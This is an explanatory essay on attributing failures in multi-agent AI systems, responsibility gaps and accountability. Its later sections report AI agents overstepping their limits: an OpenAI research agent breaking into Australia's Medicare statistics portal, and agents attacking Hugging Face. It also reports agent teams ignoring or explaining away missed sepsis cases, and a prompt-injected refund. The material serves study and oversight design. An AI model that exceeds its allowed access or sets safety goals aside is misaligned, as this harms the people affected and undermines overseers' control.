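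Experts who receive no such rule often disagree. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web before writing code, while another might accept the opposite order. *Rethinking Failure Attribution* argues that models had scored poorly largely because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. A model sampled several times gave answers that covered much of the range of expert opinion. The criticism of the benchmark scores is fair, but a developer who gets several plausible answers still has to decide what to fix.

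To avoid disputed labels, researchers can create failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept the runs that failed as a result. The cause of each failure is then known, but injecting an error can leave clues that reveal where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined runs of an agent that plays text games. In 310 of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error, so picking the last step with reasoning was enough to find it. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the same models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Three general models without this training, including Claude Sonnet 5, scored 56% to 59% on the original runs, and the two they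 retested with the added reasoning lost at most 9 points.

Natural failures are a better guide than injected errors to what happens in practice. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple program that looked only at the words of one step at a time found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 55 natural failures.

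| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | 184 natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Step-by-step method on the same failures, with three models, in *DeFA* (2026) | 184 natural | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | 220 natural | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, with replay | 220 natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Xu and Gao, GPT-4.1 on AFTraj | 55 natural | Not tested | 54.5% |
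| Xu and Gao, three general models on text games | 311 injected | Not tested | 56–59% |

The rows do not form a trend because they differ in agents, rules and run length. They do indicate that the 14.2% figure from 2025 is out of date as an estimate of what models can do. But a firm that used one of these methods to identify the faulty step would still often get the wrong one.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

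Rerunning the agents with one thing changed, as described earlier, can also test whether an error was decisive. The investigator restores the network to its state just before the step in question and changes only that step. In TraceElephant, adding such replays raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed accuracy in identifying the responsible agent. The gain is small, but accuracy here means agreement with human labels, which a replay might correctly contradict.

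*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. Shah's method has the agent choose again at a given step under the same conditions and counts how often the bad outcome returns.

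Choosing again at an early step also reruns every later step. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem to matter because the agent gets another chance at the later decision that determines the outcome. Shah instead looks for the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, and treats the agent as committed after that.

When two steps cause a failure only in combination, replaying them one at a time makes each look fully responsible, as in the parts case. Shah adds Shapley values to divide the effect between the steps. In an artificial example with a known answer, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two equally necessary steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one, when the total should have been 0.91. Shah tested the method on artificial models with planted causes, and excludes real tools with lasting effects, such as payments.

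The computation needed rises quickly with the number of steps. Twenty steps form more than a million possible groups, so Shah samples them. Even testing one step at a time can take many reruns. A 66-step run would need 660 partial reruns if each step were tested with five continuations from the original action and five from a changed one.

### Chance recoveries

When a failed run succeeds after a change, it might have succeeded without the change. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from three kinds of multi-agent system. When they reran a task, the same failure came back only 68% of the time, even with the model at its least random setting. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point and running only the rest live raised this to 81%. In one set-up in *MASIF* (2026), restarting failed runs unchanged rescued 42.1% of them, and correcting the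 suspected error brought no clear further benefit.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) guarded against this with a placebo. They had a model choose one step of a failed run and replace one action. They then ran five continuations with the new action and five with the original as the placebo, and scored the model on the difference in success rates. The runs came from single agents in a simulated back office, where the researchers could restore every earlier state exactly. On 62 failures, the highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though its lead over the others could be due to chance. Restarting at a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time, and without a placebo the researchers would have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

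In one of these failures, a customer was due compensation for late deliveries, and the agent sent an email in which something required was missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five for the original. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

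Scoring models against labels can rank them differently from scoring them by replay. GPT-6 Astra came eighth when Canale and Soulis scored models by their success at repairing runs, but it would have come first if they had scored each model by whether it picked the step that most other models picked. They point out that their score credits an effective repair even if it doesn't correct the earliest cause. For example, a late email can make up for an early oversight.

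Restoring a run faithfully is also difficult. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov (2026) restored saved states that were identical by a standard digital fingerprint. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but in two comparisons they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 and 20 of the 24. Getting the same result from repeated replays therefore doesn't prove that they match what happened in the original run. Pakhomov wants researchers who attribute an agent's behaviour to its history to carry out the intervention and report how faithfully they restored the run.

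Even perfect replay would not settle the dispute over labels in the parts case. It could confirm that the misreading and the two missed checks each made the difference, but the firms would have to agree on a rule for naming just one of them, such as choosing the earliest error or the missed check.

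## Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands

Even if the four firms in the parts case agree that B's misreading and the two missed checks each made a difference, they still have to settle whether anyone is responsible, in the sense of deserving blame. Nobody at any of the firms decided to buy 10,000 parts or knew that the purchase was under way. When nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

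### From government offices to learning machines

Part of the difficulty is older than AI. In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming either whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking what each official caused, and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

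The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Several teams, often from different companies, may build one system, so an injured user can't easily find out whose work failed. She described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) added a difficulty that would arise even with a single maker. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. A machine that learns in use does not fit this division. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the traffic, and one leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted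 this, and it could not have removed all such errors in advance because the lifts learn by trial and error. Matthias considers it unjust to blame people for what they could not sufficiently control, and unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concludes that society faces a responsibility gap.

Agents built on language models usually keep the same internal settings while they work. But their behaviour depends on what they read, including messages from other firms' agents that their developers never saw, so Matthias's worry still applies. Combined with the problem of many hands, it gives an argument about networks:

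1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew about it and had control over it.
2. No person had both knowledge of and control over what the network did.
3. AI agents cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what the network did.

### What people should have known

Taken literally, the first premise would excuse anyone who took care not to find out. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who did not foresee a particular mistake are not excused if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as when a drilling team has strong incentives to finish quickly and may cut corners on safety. B's managers could not have predicted that their agent would misread A's order. But they should have known that firms count goods in different units, and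 they were arguably negligent if they let the agent place orders of any size without confirming the unit.

People can also have duties because of their role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, John Ladd and Donald Gotterbarn reject accounts of responsibility that are mainly about blame and punishment, and focus instead on identifying and fulfilling such duties. If D's payments manager is supposed to make sure that unusual invoices get a second look, the manager is at fault for not arranging this, regardless of what they knew about this invoice.

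Someone can also take on responsibility in advance. Thompson suggests that after a failure, an organisation should separate individual errors from structural defects, then appoint specific people to monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, they can be blamed for the next disaster, even if many people contribute to it. He wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to depend on it. In a network that spans several firms, the overseers would also need access to information that each firm prefers to keep private.

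These cases support a weaker premise, that people are responsible only if they could have learned about the danger and done something about it. Anyone arguing for a gap then has to show that nobody met this lower standard.

### The choice to deploy

A firm that can't follow what its agent does has still chosen to deploy it. Matthias touches on this in his footnotes. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without warning of the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, so he regards its errors as a risk that society has decided to accept.

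This defence is much weaker for the parts case, because people were available to review the orders. A could have asked an employee to approve purchases above 2,000 parts, and B could have done the same for orders it passed on. Firms that skip such steps to save time control the risk, even if they don't control the particular misreading.

The argument for a responsibility gap has to show that nobody is to blame for a harm, not just that the blame seems too small for it. Blame can seem too small because choosing a risk is not the same as choosing an outcome. Suppose two firms deploy the same agent with the same limits, and only one deployment happens to cause harm. That firm seems to have more to answer for, but blame for the choice can't explain the difference, since both firms made the same one. Thompson recognises a similar problem in large organisations, where the harm can still seem out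 of proportion to everything individuals did, even after investigators have blamed each of them as far as is fair.

### When a group decision leaves nobody responsible

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for a group decision whose outcome no individual member is responsible for. In work published in 2011, they trace such voids to causal, normative and epistemic reasons (epistemic reasons concern what the members knew). On their account, roughly, a member is responsible for an outcome if their action contributed to it and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute.

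The 5–0 vote to release a faulty program leaves no void by this standard, at least if we treat the voters as capable of responsibility. Each voter contributed to the harm and could have voted against the release. A void could arise if all five had relied on a test report that was wrong through nobody's fault. They would still have contributed to the harm, but none would have had a good reason to vote differently.

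A stricter definition leads to the opposite conclusion about the ordinary 5–0 vote. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) hold an agent responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. No single voter had one, so nobody is responsible. Using this definition to assign blame would mean accepting an excuse Thompson warns against: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one voter, it works for all of them, and anyone could avoid blame by acting in a large enough group.

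The stricter definition is more useful for comparing ways of making decisions. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives Halpern's example of two factories that pollute a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute it, so either could have saved them and both are responsible. Researchers in this field call it diffusion of responsibility when more than one agent is responsible. If we set aside what the agents knew, the parts case also has diffusion instead of a gap, because B's, C's and D's agents could each have prevented the unwanted purchase.

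When agents decide in turn and each sees all earlier moves, their responsibility can overlap. Naumov and Tao give the example of a bill that the US Congress passes and the President vetoes, after which Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can rule out such overlap only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the agents' moves always lead to a point where one agent alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when agents have full information, elected dictatorships are also the only procedures without gaps.

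An operator could apply this by giving one agent or person the final say on every order. It would then be clear who was to blame for a mistake, but if B's agent had the final say and nobody checked its orders, there would probably be more mistakes. The theorems also assume that each agent knows what the others did, whereas in the parts case no agent knew about the misreading.

### Whose decision is a majority decision?

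Suppose three agents decide whether to release a new version of a program. The rules allow a release only if the program has been tested and the customer has authorised it. The agents judge the evidence differently:

| | Tested? | Authorised? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

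If the vote-counting software polls the agents on each condition separately, both conditions get a majority and the program is released. If it polls them only on whether to release the program, the majority votes no. The majority's three answers are inconsistent even though every agent reasoned correctly from its own beliefs, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

Suppose that the software counts the conditions separately and that the customer had not authorised the release. Agents 2 and 3 can both point out that they opposed the release. Agent 1 wanted it but could not have caused it alone. Agents 1 and 3 were wrong about the authorisation, though Agent 3's mistake would have done no harm if the software had counted its overall verdict. The person who chose the voting rule also affected the outcome, because the other rule would have stopped the release without any change in the agents'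 judgements. If that person knew, or should have known, that the rule could approve a release that most of the agents opposed, they bear a good part of the responsibility.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements that meets a few natural conditions can always avoid such contradictions. To keep its views consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group organised to do this can be an agent in its own right, and that it can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. A company with a board and written policies may qualify. Three language models and a vote counter probably don't, since nothing in the arrangement lets the group notice a contradiction and reconsider.

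In a 2021 paper on group agency and AI, List tentatively argues that some artificial systems might, like corporations, qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. If so, the premise that AI agents cannot bear responsibility is at best true of present systems.

Critics can object that holding machines responsible would let people escape blame. An agent has no money or career to lose, and its operator can replace it within minutes, so a company could blame the agent and lose almost nothing. Corporations are different because, as Thompson notes, their individual members suffer the consequences when the organisation takes the blame. List partly addresses this worry by suggesting that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability for them. Blame, like degrees of causal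 responsibility, also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so blaming an agent need not reduce what its developer or owner deserves, though it does little for the people harmed as long as agents have nothing to lose.

### Real gaps and hidden responsibility

Responsibility that seems to be missing may only be hard to see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose firm A had an employee approve 400 of its agents' purchases in an eight-hour day, which leaves just over a minute for each. The employee approves the 10,000 parts, and A announces that a human made the final decision. This hides the role of the managers who decided how much time the employee would have.

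In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", policies or systems that cut the connection between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them. Suppose C's agent refuses to take back the 9,000 parts because valid orders are final, and C's staff cannot override it. A's complaint then never reaches anyone who could change the policy. Automation makes such sinks easy to build. As the Blog of the APA (2023) points out, a computer can consider only the kinds of information it is equipped to receive, so it can't account for unusual circumstances that nobody planned for.

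An investigator who suspects a responsibility gap can look for people who could have reduced the danger with reasonable effort and who knew about it or should have known. In the July 2026 incident, these included the OpenAI staff who knew of an earlier message board but saw no need to stop the test. But blaming only them would risk making them a crumple zone, taking blame that the company shares because it had not extended its monitoring to these tests.

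Even if the four firms define their terms, limit what their agents can spend and test the agents together, a real responsibility gap could still arise from a harmful interaction that no reasonable person would have expected. Matthias describes how society already treats such accidents with ordinary machines. If a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay on every signal, we blame nobody and share the cost. A gap in blame can therefore be fair, provided that someone has first looked for the people who could have prevented the harm.

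### Do agents in groups take less responsibility?

Members of a group can also fail to prevent harm because each leaves it to the others. Psychologists call this behavior diffusion of responsibility, whereas Naumov and Tao use the term for cases in which several agents could each have prevented an outcome. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), 85% of participants went for help when they believed that only they could hear someone having a seizure, compared with 31% when they thought four others could hear it too.

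Language models also behave differently in groups. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm one person for the benefit of many. Each model judged the dilemmas alone and in discussions with one or two copies of itself. When the harm was direct, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, the odds of a more approving rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, did not change significantly. GPT-4.1's ratings shifted only in groups of three.

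Keshmirian and colleagues did not measure whether the agents felt or took less responsibility, so their results do not show that the agents did. Agents in groups also went through six rounds of argument, which may have changed the ratings. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) removes the exchange of messages and still reports that models reason less independently in a social setting. However, an agent that reasons less independently does not necessarily ignore harm.

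Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Aligning AI Teams*, giving the same work to single Claude agents and to teams of nine. Each team had a project manager and eight coders who could not message one another. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

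Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, and the other models ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team did on a different task.

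To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients. When agents in teams noticed, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, and some ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, and adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points. In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from about 12 points to 10. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The coders also weren't simply careless, since developers often want agents to stay within their assigned task, and a coder that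 rewrote other agents' work without permission could cause harm too.

In the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what safety required and to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. On average, teams with both the document and the lead caught 32 percentage points more cases than the basic teams, and teams with only the lead caught 26 points more. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. The combination of document and lead was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

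The safety lead resembles the overseers Thompson recommends, since it has a definite duty and the means to carry it out. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams of Claude models that worked towards a common goal. Four firms with different interests would first have to agree whose agent should be the safety lead and how far it could interfere with the others.

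## Accountability: who must answer to whom

Firm A can demand an explanation for the 9,000 unwanted parts before anyone has settled who is to blame. It may not get one, because a company is not obliged to answer just because someone has a grievance against it.

### An actor and a forum

Many researchers start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 description of accountability, in which an actor has a duty to explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament or a customer with a contract.

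In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who lost could face trial and possibly exile or death. Cranefield and his co-author Oren, who take this example from a history by Day and Klein, contrast it with an estate audit, in which an auditor checks a steward's books against a clear standard. The parts case calls for both kinds of accountability. Anyone with B's log can check that its agent ordered 10,000 parts. But it is debatable whether the agent should have asked what a lot was, so B would have to persuade A as well as show its records.

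Consequences need not be punishments. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from work on public services: correcting the error, penalising whoever was responsible, compensating for the harm, and preventing the error from happening again. B might, respectively, take the parts back, lose A's business, pay for storage, or agree with A on what "lot" means.

### Transparency, responsibility and liability

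Suppose B posts its agent's complete log online. A's staff can find the line that turned 10 lots into 10,000 parts, but B is still not accountable to them, because nobody at B has to answer when A's staff ask why it had no check on large orders. The political scientist Jonathan Fox, whose work Cranefield and Oren review, calls accountability "soft" when people can demand answers and "hard" only when someone can also impose sanctions or compensation.

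A person can be responsible for an outcome without having a duty to answer to anyone for it. In an example from Melvin Dubnick, a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger helped cause the marriage but owes nobody an account of it.

A company can also meet a liability without giving an account. If B's contract requires it to refund any wrong delivery, whatever the cause, B can pay the refund without explaining the error. A gets its money back but never learns what went wrong, so it can't tell whether the same thing will happen with the next order.

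### A late account: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and that the company's review had found no evidence that it accessed patients' records.

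OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he opened with an apology, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said the company had not gone to ministers because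 staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

| Bovens's element | What happened | What was late or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI answered for its agent | Its head did not appear |
| Forum | Services Australia, then ministers, then a parliamentary committee | The first notice went to a public inbox |
| Duty to explain | OpenAI reported the breach voluntarily | The report came 83 days after the breach |
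| Questions | The committee questioned Kwon in public | The hearing took place 109 days after the breach |
| Judgement | The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable" | The government published its review's recommendations but not its findings |
| Consequences | OpenAI apologised, changed its monitoring and promised a local task force | By November, the government had announced no penalty |

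The duty to explain was the weakest element. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, notes that companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents. The forum also relied on the actor to tell it that an incident had occurred. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, but the committee would have needed access to those transcripts to check this.

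In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. This would give Australia a permanent forum with the power to impose consequences. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only call for officials to consider a reporting requirement, and that they set no start date.

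A duty to report would also cover only what a company has noticed, and OpenAI took nearly two months to record this breach. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old data for incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

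Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost and so a weaker source, says the government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. It also says federal police had opened no investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Several relations at once

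The Medicare case involved a single agent with one company behind it. A network needs more lines of accountability. C's agent should be able to ask B's agent whether the request for 10,000 parts is correct, and get an answer. Each agent must also account to its principal, and each firm to its trading partners. When harm spreads to outsiders, the firms may have to answer to a regulator or the public as well.

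A good account in one of these relations can be useless in another. C's agent can tell C that it accepted a valid order at a good price, which satisfies C but doesn't help A. Likewise, the agents on the message board of July 2026 approved and vetoed one another's plans, although nobody with the right to decide had made them answerable to one another.

The relations also depend on one another. If A has a contract only with B, it will expect B to account for the whole purchase, including C's acceptance and D's payment. B can do this only if C and D account to B. Matteo Baldoni and colleagues, whose work Cranefield and Oren summarise, represent this arrangement as a tree, in which each agent builds its account of a job from its own records and the accounts it receives of the parts. If D refuses to explain its payment because the details are confidential, B's account to A will also lack that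 explanation.

### Agents that take part in accountability

Most research treats an AI system as something that people must account for. Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent would need in order to explain its own conduct, demand explanations from others, and change what it does as a result.

They imagine an earthquake zone where a human operator supervises robots from several countries. A supply robot makes way for one that is rescuing casualties, takes a detour, and meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and injured people get worse. The operator asks the supply robot why it did not take the direct route, then asks the rescue robot why it was in the way, and accepts both answers. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial map. It replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours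 old.

The operator cuts the limit to one hour, sends a drone with the supplies, and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator had not asked a maintenance technician about the change. The operator's supervisor demands an account from the operator and makes such consultation compulsory.

Questioning adds to a log by letting the operator follow up on earlier answers. In the example, this revealed the faulty rule and later the operator's own mistake. Cranefield and Oren's robots consult explicit rules and report them truthfully, but an agent built on a language model may have no such rule to cite. The run that made the decision may also have ended before anyone asks about it, in which case a new run would read the log and produce a plausible explanation. The forum would have to check that explanation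 against other evidence, as it would with an account from a person who was not present.

Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, not a working system. One problem is deciding when an agent owes an explanation. A taxi driver who estimated 20 to 30 minutes owes none for taking 25, although 20 was possible. If the trip takes 31, the passenger must decide whether complaining is worth the trouble, which may depend on whether they missed a flight. Agents also need a notion of best practice, or they could blame every failure on chance. If a city's drains can handle a once-in-20-years storm and other cities build to the same standard, the city has a defence after a once-in-a-century flood.

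An agent would also have to decide in advance what to record, such as what it knew at each decision and which options it considered. Later it would have to select from those records, because few people can use a whole trace. That gives the agent under scrutiny some control over the evidence, so the forum needs to be able to ask "why" and "what if" questions and request more evidence. If the remedy for every failure is another check for everyone, the checks accumulate, so Cranefield and Oren want ways to target remedies at the agents that need them. They suggest that language models could help run the questioning and choose remedies, and they propose a simulated disaster with gradually harder conditions as a test.

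### Commitments and norms

Earlier researchers concentrated on what agents owe one another. For Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh, accountability concerns how each principal thinks the others ought to act, and therefore what they expect of one another. Researchers in this tradition often express such expectations as commitments. A commitment specifies a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result. When the condition is met, the debtor owes the creditor the result, and if it does not follow, the creditor has grounds to demand an explanation. Commitments are attractive for dealings between firms because the creditor does not need to know how the debtor's agent works.

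In the parts case, C committed to B that it would deliver 10,000 parts if B ordered them, and it did. B committed to A that it would arrange the delivery of 10 lots if A ordered them. B kept this commitment if a lot is 1,000 parts but broke it if a lot is 100. Commitments can therefore show exactly who may call whom to account, but only after the firms have agreed on what the terms mean.

Norms are rules for everyone in a given position, such as "confirm any order above 2,000 parts". Baldoni and colleagues designed a procedure that settles what an agent is accountable for when it joins an organisation. The agent learns what powers come with a role before taking it on, and it is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. Before accepting a goal, it can state what resources it needs. If it asks for too little, the organisation agrees to the request, and the goal proves impossible,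 the agent must answer for the failure because it in effect declared the goal possible.

This is a reasonable way to divide assigned work, but it covers harm that agents do outside their assignments less well. Nobody gave the agents of July 2026 the goal of attacking Hugging Face. Under these rules, they would be accountable for the attack only if they had also accepted a duty to stay within their tasks. Cranefield and Oren add that Baldoni and colleagues assume fairly similar agents with a common view of the task, and treat an account as a single list of events. Agents from different firms might disagree about what the task was and would need to settle the disagreement by argument.

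### Sanctions for an agent with nothing to lose

Bovens's last element, consequences, is the hardest to apply to an agent. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder at goals for which it could face sanctions. That may hold for software designed to maximise a score that includes the penalty. But a language model has nothing of its own to lose, and the run that caused the harm may be over by the time a forum reaches its verdict. One could therefore object that calling such an agent accountable is pretence.

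Some sanctions work whether or not the agent cares about them. B can take away its agent's permission to place orders above 2,000 parts, so the agent can't repeat the mistake. This protects A, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to be careful with the orders it can still place.

Retraining can change how the agent handles those orders, which serves another purpose of accountability, learning from failure. But B may rent the model from a developer that has no duty to retrain it. Retraining also changes the model for every customer who uses the new version, including those whose agents did nothing wrong. And training a model on its detected failures may teach it to avoid detection.

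Loss of reputation could be a sanction if other firms refused to deal with an agent that had a bad record. The lost business would hurt the agent's owner, but the owner might relaunch it under another name unless its identity were hard to change.

Consequences therefore have to fall on the principal. Firm B can lose money and customers, so it has a reason to choose its agent carefully, limit it and supervise it. An agent can do much of the explaining, and restricting or retraining it may prevent a repeat, but the principal should be responsible for the explanation and bear the consequences if it is false or inadequate. Otherwise a firm could avoid accountability by having an agent answer every complaint.

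### Alqithami's adaptive framework

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) presents a framework that automates much of the accountability process for multi-agent systems (MAS). The framework has an audit ledger, a detector for harmful norms (patterns of behaviour that nobody programmed), and a supervisor that intervenes against the agents it identifies as most responsible.

At each step, every agent sends the ledger a short record with the time, its identity, its reward, and digital fingerprints of what it observed and did. The software links records that help predict later ones. It then weights each chain of links from an agent's action to a violation by 0.8 to the power of the chain's length. If one agent's action is one link away from the violation and another's is two, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so they get 56% and 44% of the responsibility. As with mutual information,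 a common signal can make two agents appear linked.

The detector follows a measure of trouble, *Z*, such as inequality between the agents' rewards, and keeps a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ − *μ* − *δ*)

Here *μ* is the normal level and *δ* is an allowance for small fluctuations. Suppose the normal level is 0.30, the allowance is 0.05 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 0.20. If inequality rises to 0.40 and stays there, the total grows by 0.05 a step and sets off the alarm at the fourth. The detector also adjusts the alarm level to keep false alarms near a chosen rate.

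After an alarm, the supervisor first reduces the rewards of the agents with the highest responsibility scores. If an agent keeps offending, the supervisor installs a patch that blocks the forbidden actions. If the supervisor detects possible collusion, it can weaken the link between two agents. Three separate alarms within 300 seconds freeze the agents' learning so that a human can step in.

Alqithami's main theorem sets a ceiling on the long-run share of steps with violations:

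*η* = *αH* / (*λH* − *g*)

In this formula, *α* is the false-alarm rate, *H* is the number of steps a penalty lasts, *λ* is the penalty per step and *g* is the most a hostile agent can gain per step. The theorem requires *λH* to exceed *g*. It also assumes that the ledger loses at most 20% of records and receives the rest within three steps. Finally, it assumes that each agent communicates with a limited number of others, that agents change their behaviour less and less over time, and that the supervisor has enough resources to spend more than the hostile agents gain.

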